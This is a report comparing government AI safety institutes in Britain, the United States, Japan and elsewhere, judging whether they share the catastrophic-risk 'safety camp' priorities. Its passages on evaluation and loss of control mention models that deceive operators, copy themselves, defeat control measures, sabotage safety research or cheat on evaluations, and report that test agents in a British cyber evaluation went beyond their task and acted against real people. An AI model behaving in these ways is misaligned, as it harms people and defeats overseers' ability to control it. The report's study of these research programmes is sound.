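# Do AI safety institutes outside Britain and the United States share the safety camp's identity?

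## What are AI safety institutes, and what would count as sharing the safety camp's identity?

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI systems. Some are part of government, and others are outside centres that a government has chosen to do the job. The first two, in Britain and the United States, date from November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France followed with their own, and the European Union has an AI Office that does similar work and also enforces the EU's AI law. Several of these bodies don't have the word "safety" in their official names.

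The model for AI safety institutes came from Britain, where the government had been recruiting people from the safety camp. This is a movement of researchers, funders and organisations, mostly British and American, whose first concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the loss of human control over AI. Governments that copied the institute may have adopted the movement's priorities too, or they may have borrowed a respectable name for work they already wanted to do. Telling the two apart requires agreed criteria.

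### From Bletchley to eight institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the AI safety institute model to the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee that the Prime Minister had announced a permanent successor, the AI Safety Institute, on 26 October.

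Six days later Britain opened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part, including the United States, China, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France. Their joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), identified particular risks at the "frontier" of AI. The signatories used this term chiefly for general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", now usually called frontier models, but also for some narrow systems that could do harm. They named two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

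This is the safety camp's language in an intergovernmental document. But one paragraph earlier in the Declaration, the same governments listed fairness, accountability, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection, and called all these issues "critically important". They also left each country free to classify risks according to its own circumstances. A government could sign whether it cared mainly about discrimination, bioweapons or economic growth, so its signature is poor evidence of what its institute would later put first.

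The American government announced its institute at the same summit. According to TIME, both governments wanted the technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models themselves. By early 2025 there were eight such bodies, and most had joined an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

| Jurisdiction | Name at founding | Founded | Host at founding |
|---|---|---|---|
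| Britain | AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| United States | US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Commerce |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| European Union | AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission |
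| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, with the economy ministry |

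The dates mark different kinds of events. In *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), Japan's economy ministry, METI, announced a new organisation with its own director. In Singapore, NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) records the day a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, gave the title to an existing university centre. The Digital Trust Centre had been running since October 2022 on a grant of 50 million Singapore dollars for research into "trust technologies". France was a member of the international network before it founded its present institute.

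Britain's body is now called the AI Security Institute. It moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, when the government broke up the department that had housed it (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The American body has changed its name twice and now appears on NIST's website as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

This report compares the British and American bodies with the other six. Calling those six "non-Anglophone" would be imprecise, because Canada is mostly English-speaking and Singapore governs in English.

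### What the institutes do

Most of the institutes' work involves evaluation, which means structured testing of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One common method is red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or cause harm. In November 2024, for example, the British and American institutes reported on their pre-release tests of a version of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had measured its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and had tried to get past the safeguards meant to stop it from answering harmful requests. TIME reported that both institutes found testers could "routinely" circumvent those safeguards.

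The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three functions: to evaluate advanced AI systems, do foundational safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. It would not regulate anyone, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a company's decision to release a model. Companies would share information with it voluntarily.

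Its early evaluations were to cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that could help an attacker, for instance in cybercrime or in biological and chemical science;
- societal impacts, among them privacy harms, biased outputs and systemic discrimination;
- the strength of a system's safeguards and security;
- loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

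The institute planned to study loss of control by measuring whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help, or adapt when people try to intervene. It also considered tracking whether people could use AI systems to build more powerful ones. These are the safety camp's characteristic worries. But the plan also included societal impacts alongside these, and the paper proposed building that work on existing British programmes, including Bridging Responsible AI Divides.

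A year later, Araujo and colleagues tried to identify what the new bodies had in common. They grouped Britain, the United States and Japan as a "first wave". In their account, all three institutes were governmental and technical, had a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI, and lacked regulatory powers. All three worked through research, standards and international cooperation, and evaluation was central to each. They excluded the EU AI Office because it regulates the European market, though it has a safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models. They called Singapore and Canada "potentially similar" but had too little public information to be sure. South Korea, which had no institute yet, does not appear.

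The French government had put innovation ahead of safety in its AI policy and had turned the next summit in the series into an "AI Action Summit". Araujo and colleagues therefore thought France might start a second wave of institutes that would stress innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety, and that this model could appeal to developing countries. They pointed to India, where people in the policy debate were thinking first of health, education and agriculture. They wrote that as of August 2024 they did not have enough information to analyse this possibility.

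The classification is useful for comparing how the bodies are built, but it is weaker evidence of what their staff believe. Japan's institute, for example, has the British form but partly different origins. Araujo and colleagues write that the Bletchley process heavily influenced all three first-wave institutes. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) traces its origins to both the British summit and the earlier Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7 countries, under Japan's chairmanship, agreed guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers.

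### The quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics

The safety camp competes for governments' attention with a field usually called AI ethics. Researchers and campaigners in that field care more about harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions about jobs or credit, surveillance, and the treatment of badly paid workers who label data and screen violent material for AI companies. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe a continuing struggle between the two fields over scarce attention, preparedness and funding. They say this struggle increasingly shapes which risks governments put first.

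AI safety and AI ethics have different intellectual origins. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed artificial general intelligence as a threat to human existence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) then turned this worry into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from gaming the measure of success it was trained on, or how to supervise a system too capable for its supervisors to check. AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. Its researchers ask whether a system treats people fairly, who is responsible for harm, and whether those affected can understand how a decision was reached. Safety researchers tend to diagnose a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers ask whose objective it was and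 see a social system that repeats old injustices at scale.

Critics mainly accuse the safety camp of distraction. They argue that money, talent and public attention are limited, so any share spent on a speculative future disaster is lost to people, often from marginalised groups, whom AI is harming now, and justice for them is postponed. The safety camp replies that the stakes are high, and that if the worst outcome is permanent, people have to prepare for it before there is any record of harm. Some also complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" often lack the technical detail an engineer would need to act on them. The distraction charge is strongest where one office with a fixed budget has to choose what to test, as a small government institute does.

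The headline figures make it look easier than it is to judge how deep the split goes. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. Yet by the same keyword count, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both sides. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to sort 3,555 papers and classed 95.4% as "disengaged" from the other field. Only 32 papers attacked it outright. Any paper that never mentioned the other field got the lowest engagement score, but a technical paper on a topic such as interpretability may have no reason to mention it. The 95.4% figure is therefore a much better measure of silence than of hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found shared ground, notably on transparency,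 reproducibility and weak governance.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) acknowledges that financial interests and competition contribute to the split, but calls it simplistic to attribute the split entirely to them.

### The safety camp as a movement

The safety camp is a camp because its members share a dense network of institutions as well as a worry. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Bostrom led the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford until it closed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety campaigns and does research, the Centre for the Governance of AI works on policy, and two small non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, helped develop the practice of testing models for dangerous abilities. The large AI companies also have safety teams, and people often move between these organisations and the British institute.

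Much of the safety camp's money has come from a few philanthropists. The largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which is backed by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Many of the funders and researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Roytburg and Miller note that the movement came to treat preventing human extinction as a long-term moral priority.

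The camp's vocabulary is distinctive enough to help trace its influence in documents. "Existential risk" is a risk to humanity's survival or its whole future. "Alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. "Scalable oversight" is the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors, and "scheming" is the hidden pursuit of a goal by an AI system that appears to cooperate. CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or hazards) also appears in these documents, but the camp took it from defence ministries, which had used it for decades.

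### Five tests of a shared identity

Identity covers both what a body puts first and how it understands itself. Nobody can observe that directly in a government office, but five things leave a public record:

1. the definition of safety that the body uses;
2. its mandate and host ministry;
3. what it tests;
4. its staff, money and partners;
5. how it names and describes itself.

Whether an institute shares the safety camp's definition of safety depends on which risks it emphasizes, not just which ones it lists. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) uses the term "Catastrophic Conception" for the view that the field is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, and finds that view even in sources that begin with a broader definition. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is especially concerned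 with existential risk. An institute that uses "safety" to mean product reliability, privacy and fairness, and mentions catastrophe in passing, does not share the camp's definition. The paper argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and other risks, so a broad definition need not come from hostility to the camp.

An institute's mandate shows what its government wants done. An instruction to find out whether models could escape human control suggests the safety camp, while one to help companies sell AI abroad suggests trust-and-standards work. This work includes guides, technical standards, certification and testing tools meant to make AI products reliable and widely adopted. Much of it produces assurance, which is evidence, often from tests or certification, that a product meets stated requirements and deserves trust. The host ministry is a weaker clue, since Araujo and colleagues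 counted both the American and British institutes as first-wave, even though the American one was inside a standards agency from the start and the British one was in a science department.

The tests a body runs are probably the best evidence of whether it shares the safety camp's identity, because testing uses staff and computing power. Checks for biased answers don't help settle the question, since the British institute planned them too. Tests for help with hacking or CBRN weapons fit the safety camp's agenda, but any security ministry would want them even if it had no interest in the movement. Loss-of-control tests, which check whether a model deceives its operators or resists being corrected, are much better evidence. A government that funds them has taken up a worry that hardly anyone outside the safety camp was working on until a few years ago.

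Recruitment is ambiguous evidence of whether an institute shares the safety camp's identity. The American and British institutes both hired prominent safety researchers: Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, joined the American one, and Geoffrey Irving, known for work on AI safety through debate, joined the British one. But in 2023 most people who could test frontier models worked at AI companies or a few non-profits, so a government with no sympathy for the camp might have hired many of the same people. The British institute also recruited more widely. In a progress report, it noted that David Krueger, who was returning to academia and to advocacy around AI safety, and Rumman Chowdhury, best known for her work on algorithmic bias, were stepping back from their early roles. The institute measured its staffing by the team's combined years of experience with frontier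 AI, which rose from 150 to 168 between November and January. For institutes elsewhere, joint projects and grants will often be better evidence than a staff list, especially where a partner comes from the safety camp and the institute had others to choose from.

How an institute describes itself over several years is better evidence of its identity than its name, which a minister can quickly change. On its *About Us* page, the Singapore AI Safety Institute speaks of AI that is "safe, reliable and trustworthy", where safety is one of several qualities of a good product. The British AI Security Institute still describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, even though its name no longer includes "safety".

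An institute can pass one of these tests without passing another, because different people control the results. Ministers choose names and mandates. What an institute can test depends largely on its budget and the supply of specialists, and partly on whether companies will hand over their models. In 2024, for example, Japan's institute had the same title as the British one and a remit for AI safety, and Araujo and colleagues placed it in the first wave. But it had announced that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to take in research and evaluations from institutes abroad. It had as yet run almost no tests that could be compared with Britain's.

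## Have the British and American institutes kept that identity themselves?

Both governments have dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names since 2023. If the British and American institutes have moved away from the safety camp, an institute in Tokyo or Paris that looks unlike the camp may simply be following them. The two institutes now get quite different results on the five tests. The British institute still does the safety camp's most characteristic research, despite a name that suggests otherwise. The American one still tests whether models help with weapons and hacking, but its published mandate leaves out loss of control.

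### Where the British institute found its people

The Frontier AI Taskforce, the British institute's predecessor, took advisers from both the safety camp and the intelligence services. Its advisory board had seven members, according to techUK's *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by a technology trade association. Two were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now warns of catastrophic risk, and Paul Christiano, who had co-founded the Alignment Research Center. Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Matt Collins, the deputy national security adviser, were also members. The Taskforce explained this mix by pointing out that several risks from frontier systems touch on national security.

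The first partner organisations were also mixed. ARC Evals, the testing group that later became METR, and the Center for AI Safety belong to the camp, but Advai, a British company that tests AI products, doesn't.

When the Taskforce became an institute in November 2023, it lost two of its duties. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the science department would keep responsibility for finding new uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. The institute took over the safety research and evaluations, and no longer had to promote the technology it was testing.

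By late 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its research directors were Geoffrey Irving, the machine-learning researcher Yarin Gal and the cognitive scientist Chris Summerfield. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had helped run the Centre for the Governance of AI. The institute now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. In November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete had been Rishi Sunak's adviser on AI, so at least one of the institute's leaders comes from government rather than research.

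Staffing alone can't settle the question, but the board's membership shows that intelligence officials and alignment researchers were advising the British body together about seventeen months before its name included "security".

### What left the British remit in 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of what the institute would study. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

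Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee in a letter that other parts of the department would handle those subjects, through a programme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance. Kyle also cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Bengio led, for the possibility that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and wrote that Britain should not ignore this. Kyle probably did not want to drop loss of control, since he raised it unprompted in the letter that explained the change to Parliament.

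Ministers and the institute's leaders presented all this as continuity, but that is only partly true. In a written statement, also of 24 February, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fit "the priorities that they have always focused on", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, claimed in the press release that the focus had been on security from the start. eWeek compared the press release with the aims of November 2023, when the institute was to explore every risk from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely.

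So the institute's remit did shrink, losing the part closest to AI ethics. Judged by its working definition of safety, the institute was closer to the safety camp after the renaming than before.

### What the British institute has worked on since

A month after it was renamed, the AI Security Institute was recruiting for three teams. One was to counter misuse, and the other two, Control and Alignment, were to counter "the possibility of developers losing control of highly intelligent AI systems". Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system in check even if alignment has failed.

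The institute published a full research agenda in May 2025, which techUK (2025) summarised for its members. In the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, the risks fall into six domains:

- cyber misuse;
- dual-use science;
- criminal misuse;
- autonomous systems;
- societal resilience, which covers the effects of wide deployment on the economy and society;
- human influence, meaning manipulation, persuasion and deception by AI.

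The autonomous systems domain matters most for the comparison. Its premise is that models may become able to cause catastrophic harm on their own. The team wants to know whether models can defeat the measures meant to control them and whether they are inclined to try, including attempts "to permanently circumvent human control". The team had already built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet without help.

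The AI Security Institute has continued to study loss of control. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a chapter on the subject, which tracks how successive models perform on simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. AI research matters to the camp because an AI that speeds it up could leave people less time to react. In April 2026 the institute reported on tests of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

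The British institute also gives some of its money to outside researchers. Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* describes this fund, the Alignment Project, whose backers include the Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic funders Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. The AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* explains one strand of the fund, which pays for tests of scalable oversight and of models that might "actively try to deceive us". The institute was still using the safety camp's vocabulary on a British government website after the government had taken "safety" out of the institute's name.

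The institute continued to research AI's effects on society after it dropped bias. Besides working on the two domains in the agenda, it ran large experiments on how AI models persuade people, which appeared in *Science*, and in April 2026 it published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. The 2025 exclusion covered only discrimination and speech, the two subjects most likely to start a political fight.

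Since the autumn of 2026 the institute has been looking at models earlier in their development. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, argued that AI capabilities had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks were now emerging during development itself. Testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for those risks. The institute had met the problem in its own work. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) recounts that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and tightened its security before resuming most of its work.

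The October paper proposes best practice, which the institute would work out with developers and which could later inform formal technical standards. It disclaims any wish to impose requirements. Other governments' work on trust and standards takes a similar form but serves a different purpose. Their assurance schemes help customers trust a product they are thinking of buying, whereas the British institute wants a handful of companies to change how they build and supervise their most capable models, because the present methods may fail.

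Companies cooperate with the British institute voluntarily. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge the institute highly effective but point out that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

### The American institute inside a standards agency

NIST, the host of the American institute, develops measurement methods and voluntary standards for industry, and its AI institute strongly reflected this approach from the beginning. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, with Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer and an initial budget of $10 million. Kelly had been an economic policy adviser in the White House. Tabassi came from NIST, where she had led the work on its general framework for managing AI risk. Christiano, the institute's best-known recruit from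 the safety camp, ran its safety work under them. The camp had an important post there, but it influenced the institute's character less than it did in London.

NIST records that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the American institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. *National Institute of Standards and Technology*, a page from its partner Purdue University, preserves CAISI's mission statement, which made it the AI industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research on commercial systems.

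Money has been a constraint throughout. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists proposal for a stronger American body, calls CAISI's funding "precarious" and puts its budget at roughly a tenth of the British institute's, though it praises the rigour of CAISI's work. A body with so little money would have to leave out a good deal even if its leaders shared all the camp's worries.

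### From CAISI to CAISSI

The British paper of October 2026 names CAISSI, not CAISI, as a technical partner. The two are the same body.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the government's vocabulary, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order applied to agencies' websites, reports and policy documents, and that "SI" would mean whatever American law already defines as AI. The next day NIST modified its general page on the subject, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

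CAISSI's own page fits the same pattern. On it, NIST repeats CAISI's old mission sentence almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI", and lists CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, among CAISSI's news. Since the host, mission and publications all carry over, CAISSI is a new name for CAISI, not a second organisation. The old name will probably stay in use for a while, since Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

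The episode shows the risk of reading too much into names. The word "superintelligence" is closely tied to the safety camp, and *Superintelligence* is the title of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the danger of machines smarter than humans. But the word is now in the American institute's name because the president thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

### Dropped, or kept as national security?

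Many people took the renamings to mean that governments had lost interest in catastrophic risk. In a typical article, *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the trade paper Computing expected the British institute to drop bias, free speech and "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime, and saw Britain following America towards innovation without regulation. The phrase "Standards and Innovation" in the American institute's new name is easily read the same way.

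Others thought the concern had survived as a matter of national security. Kyle and Hogarth argued this about Britain. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and risks from domestic and foreign models. Its president, Brad Carson, took this as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as complementary.

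For Britain, the work published since 2025 rules out the first reading. The second is closer but understates what happened. Weapons and hacking fit under national security. Research into whether a model would deceive its supervisors or sabotage safety research fits there only if "security" also covers threats from the technology itself, with no enemy behind them. The British institute uses the word that broadly. It also still uses the word "safety", describing itself in the research agenda as the world's largest government team for "AI safety and security research".

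The American record is harder to interpret, but concern about misuse clearly survived. CAISI's mandate includes leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The centre is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that an AI system gives someone attempting a task. In May 2026 it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In June, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump ordered agencies to coordinate on the "new national security considerations" that advanced AI brings.

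Yet the centre's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", a list that leaves out loss of control. The word "demonstrable" matters because an agency that waits for a risk to be demonstrated has rejected the safety camp's case for preparing early.

Much of the rest of the mandate concerns rivalry with other countries. CAISI is to assess "adversary" systems for backdoors and foreign influence, protect American technology from burdensome regulation abroad, and help to ensure American dominance of international standards. Its output fits this mandate, and is mostly work on trust and standards that serves national interests. Since 2025 it has evaluated several models from DeepSeek and at least two from Z.ai, both Chinese companies. It has also agreed to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI, and launched an initiative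 so that people will adopt the next generation of AI "with confidence". NIST has announced that its wider AI consortium, which had more than 280 members in 2024, will now concentrate on innovation and adoption.

A few recent publications are weak evidence that the centre has had a change of heart, though its mandate has not changed. One, on its research blog, concerns models that cheat on evaluations. The camp has worried for a decade about systems that game the measure of their own success, but a measurement agency has its own reason to care, because cheating makes its results unreliable. Another, close in subject to the British October paper, sets out key practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. After a year in which several organisations' test agents acted in ways their operators had not intended, even officials in Washington may now regard some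 of what the camp feared as demonstrable.

### The yardstick that remains

The two bodies still share one programme, which tests whether frontier models help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. An institute elsewhere that runs the same tests may closely resemble the British and American ones without having been influenced by the safety camp.

The British institute works on loss of control and alignment, which are no longer in the American institute's mandate, and these topics are the better measure for the other six. An institute that studies whether AI systems could escape human control, or funds others' work on alignment, has something in common with the safety camp. One that tests for security threats, writes standards and looks after national industry is closer to the American one, and would be following a real Anglo-American model that differs from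 the safety camp's.

A fair comparison has to account for dates and for how governments divide the work. Japan and Singapore set up their institutes in early 2024, when the British one still planned to test for discrimination, so an interest in fairness at that time was consistent with the British institute's plans. Britain also keeps AI assurance in other offices. A country that puts all this work in one institute will have one that looks more commercial than Britain's, even if it does the same research on loss of control.

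## What do the Japanese and South Korean institutes mean by safety?

Japan and South Korea have kept the word "safety" in their institutes' names, although Britain and the United States have dropped it. In Japan the word mainly describes an AI product that is fair, private, secure and transparent enough for people to use with confidence. The South Korean government began closer to the safety camp. It named loss of control as one of the risks its institute would address, and later wrote safety duties for the most powerful models into law. But the South Korean institute has since turned mainly to the misuse of AI, including for weapons, and in 2026 Japan's began moving in the same direction.

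### Japan's official definition

The institute prints its definition of AI safety at the front of its annual report, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). AI safety is a state that rests on "a human-centric approach" and has four parts:

- safety and fairness, which reduce the "societal risks" of using AI;
- privacy, which prevents the inappropriate use of personal data;
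- security, which deals with "vulnerabilities in AI systems and external attacks";
- transparency, which lets people verify a system and gives them appropriate information about it.

The definition of "safety" uses the word itself, so much of its meaning depends on a footnote, where the institute explains that societal risks include physical, psychological and economic ones. Mass deaths would count as a physical risk, but the wording doesn't refer to them specifically.

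Most of the Japanese definition is also in the Bletchley Declaration, which Japan signed, but the definition contains nothing like the Declaration's warnings about frontier models, problems of control and catastrophic harm.

Even the overlap on security is smaller than it looks. The governments at Bletchley feared that people would use AI to attack computer systems, while the Japanese definition concerns attacks on the AI system itself. A model that wrote malware for criminals could still count as secure under this definition, as long as nobody had tampered with it.

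The institute has expanded the definition into ten "evaluation perspectives", which it summarises in *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). They are toxic output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. These again cover some misuse, since toxic output includes information about terrorism and crime, but they still leave out loss of control. Under security, the institute wants to stop malicious outsiders from shutting a system down. The safety camp worries about nearly the opposite, that a system's own operators will try to shut it down and fail.

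This does not mean the institute has rejected the camp's concerns. In a July 2026 presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) describes its scope as flexible and open to "global trends". It can therefore take up frontier risks without rewriting the definition, and it has begun to do so.

### From Hiroshima to twelve ministries

The G7 countries started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023. The telecommunications association ITU-AJ recounts in *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) that G7 leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles that October. In December the G7 agreed a broader policy framework. Japan has built on the process ever since, with a "Friends Group" of supportive countries and a scheme under which AI developers report on their own practices. The G7's code of conduct asks developers to look for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers and for models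 that can copy themselves. The Hiroshima process therefore doesn't explain the omissions in the institute's definition.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute on 21 December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. *Japanese and Korean AI safety bodies hold first joint technical meeting* (Akinai, 2026) reports that the institute's website gives the founding of the British and American institutes as part of the reason for its creation. The July 2026 presentation instead places the institute on a timeline of the Hiroshima process that omits Bletchley. At least abroad, the institute now prefers to present itself as the product of a Japanese initiative.

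Twelve ministries and agencies oversee the Japanese institute's work, including the defence ministry and the national police as well as the ministries for agriculture, health and transport. A council under the Cabinet Office discusses government policy on AI safety, and the institute investigates evaluation methods and standards to support it. The institute also partners with five technical organisations, including the research institute RIKEN. It calls itself a "virtual organization" and admits that so many layers, each with its own rules for handling information, make it hard to respond quickly.

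This structure may also help explain the definition. An agriculture ministry has little use for a concept of safety that covers only frontier models, whereas privacy and data quality matter to all twelve. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, also appears to come from outside the safety camp. She worked at IBM Japan before joining the insurer Sompo, where she still holds a senior post while running the institute part-time.

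### Safety as a way to get AI used

Japan's AI law came fully into force on 1 September 2025. On its page about the law, *Act on the Promotion of Research, Development and Utilisation of AI-Related Technology*, the Cabinet Office says that Japan is behind in developing and using AI, and that many of its people are anxious about the risks. Work on trust and standards addresses both problems, because people who trust a product are more likely to use it.

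Most of the institute's output is practical help for companies. Its evaluation guide explains what to check in an AI system, and its red-teaming guide explains how companies can attack their own systems before someone else does. In March 2025 the institute added a worked example to the red-teaming guide. Its testers attacked a prototype that looks up outside documents to answer questions, then published their procedure and sample reports. Companies still found it hard to turn the guides into tests, so in September 2025 the institute released open-source software and test data that they could adapt.

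A month later it set up a task force on the software with about ten companies, including NTT, Fujitsu, NEC and Microsoft. In their summary report, the members warn against both "unsafe AI", which harms users and damages its makers' reputations, and "safe but inconvenient AI", which costs too much and drives users away. They want to design AI safety as an "accelerator" of adoption, and would like companies to be able to present test results as evidence of due diligence. They also complain that the return on safety spending is hard to quantify. A company deciding whether to pay for testing would naturally want that figure, though a safety researcher worried about extinction would find it an odd thing to calculate.

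The institute's standards team takes a similar approach. It helps to run the Japanese side of SC 42, the international standards committee on AI, and its members have chaired the drafting of Japanese versions of two international standards. It also studies conformity assessment, the formal process of checking whether something meets a standard. *Release of FY 2025 Conformity Assessment Sub-Working Group Activity Report* describes how a group used human-machine teams as its example, because certifying one raises the question of whether to assess the software, the organisation that runs it, or the way people and machine interact. The annual report openly states the commercial aim of finding "a winning scenario for Japan".

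The guides for chief AI officers, published in March 2026, cover how companies can appoint an executive in charge of AI and balance returns on investment against risk and legal compliance. More than 30 organisations belong to the institute's working group on business uses, which began with robotics, healthcare, data quality and conformity assessment, and added education and geographic AI in October 2026. According to Akinai, the institute's list of risks from AI in schools includes emotional dependence and "metacognitive laziness", which roughly means that pupils stop thinking about their own thinking.

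The institute's benchmark project, JAI-Trust, is a little closer to frontier research. Eight groups are designing Japanese-language tests for bias, harmful conversations, misinformation, specialist fields, attempts to get round safeguards, information leaks, AI agents and security. The work on agents could one day cover systems that act against their operators' wishes, though the project's stated purpose is to make generative AI in Japan reliable.

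The Japanese institute reported a long list of activities for the year to March 2026, but no programme on alignment, deception or loss of control. This absence sets it apart from the British institute more than the work it did report.

### Japan's turn towards frontier misuse

In 2024 the institute planned to take in evaluations from abroad rather than do its own research, but by March 2026 it had reversed that plan. It promised in the annual report to build an environment for independent evaluation of AI, use it for "the evaluation of frontier AI abuse", and collect information on AI-enabled cyberattacks.

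The Japanese government's first AI Basic Plan, the policy programme that the AI law requires, was mainly about catching up with other countries. But the draft also called for the safety institute's staff of about 30 to roughly double "immediately", as Asia News Network reported in *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025). The Cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December 2025.

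Officials were revising it within six months. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* describes the June 2026 draft, in which the government gave more weight to cyberattacks because of advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The government also promised to work more closely with foreign agencies and AI developers.

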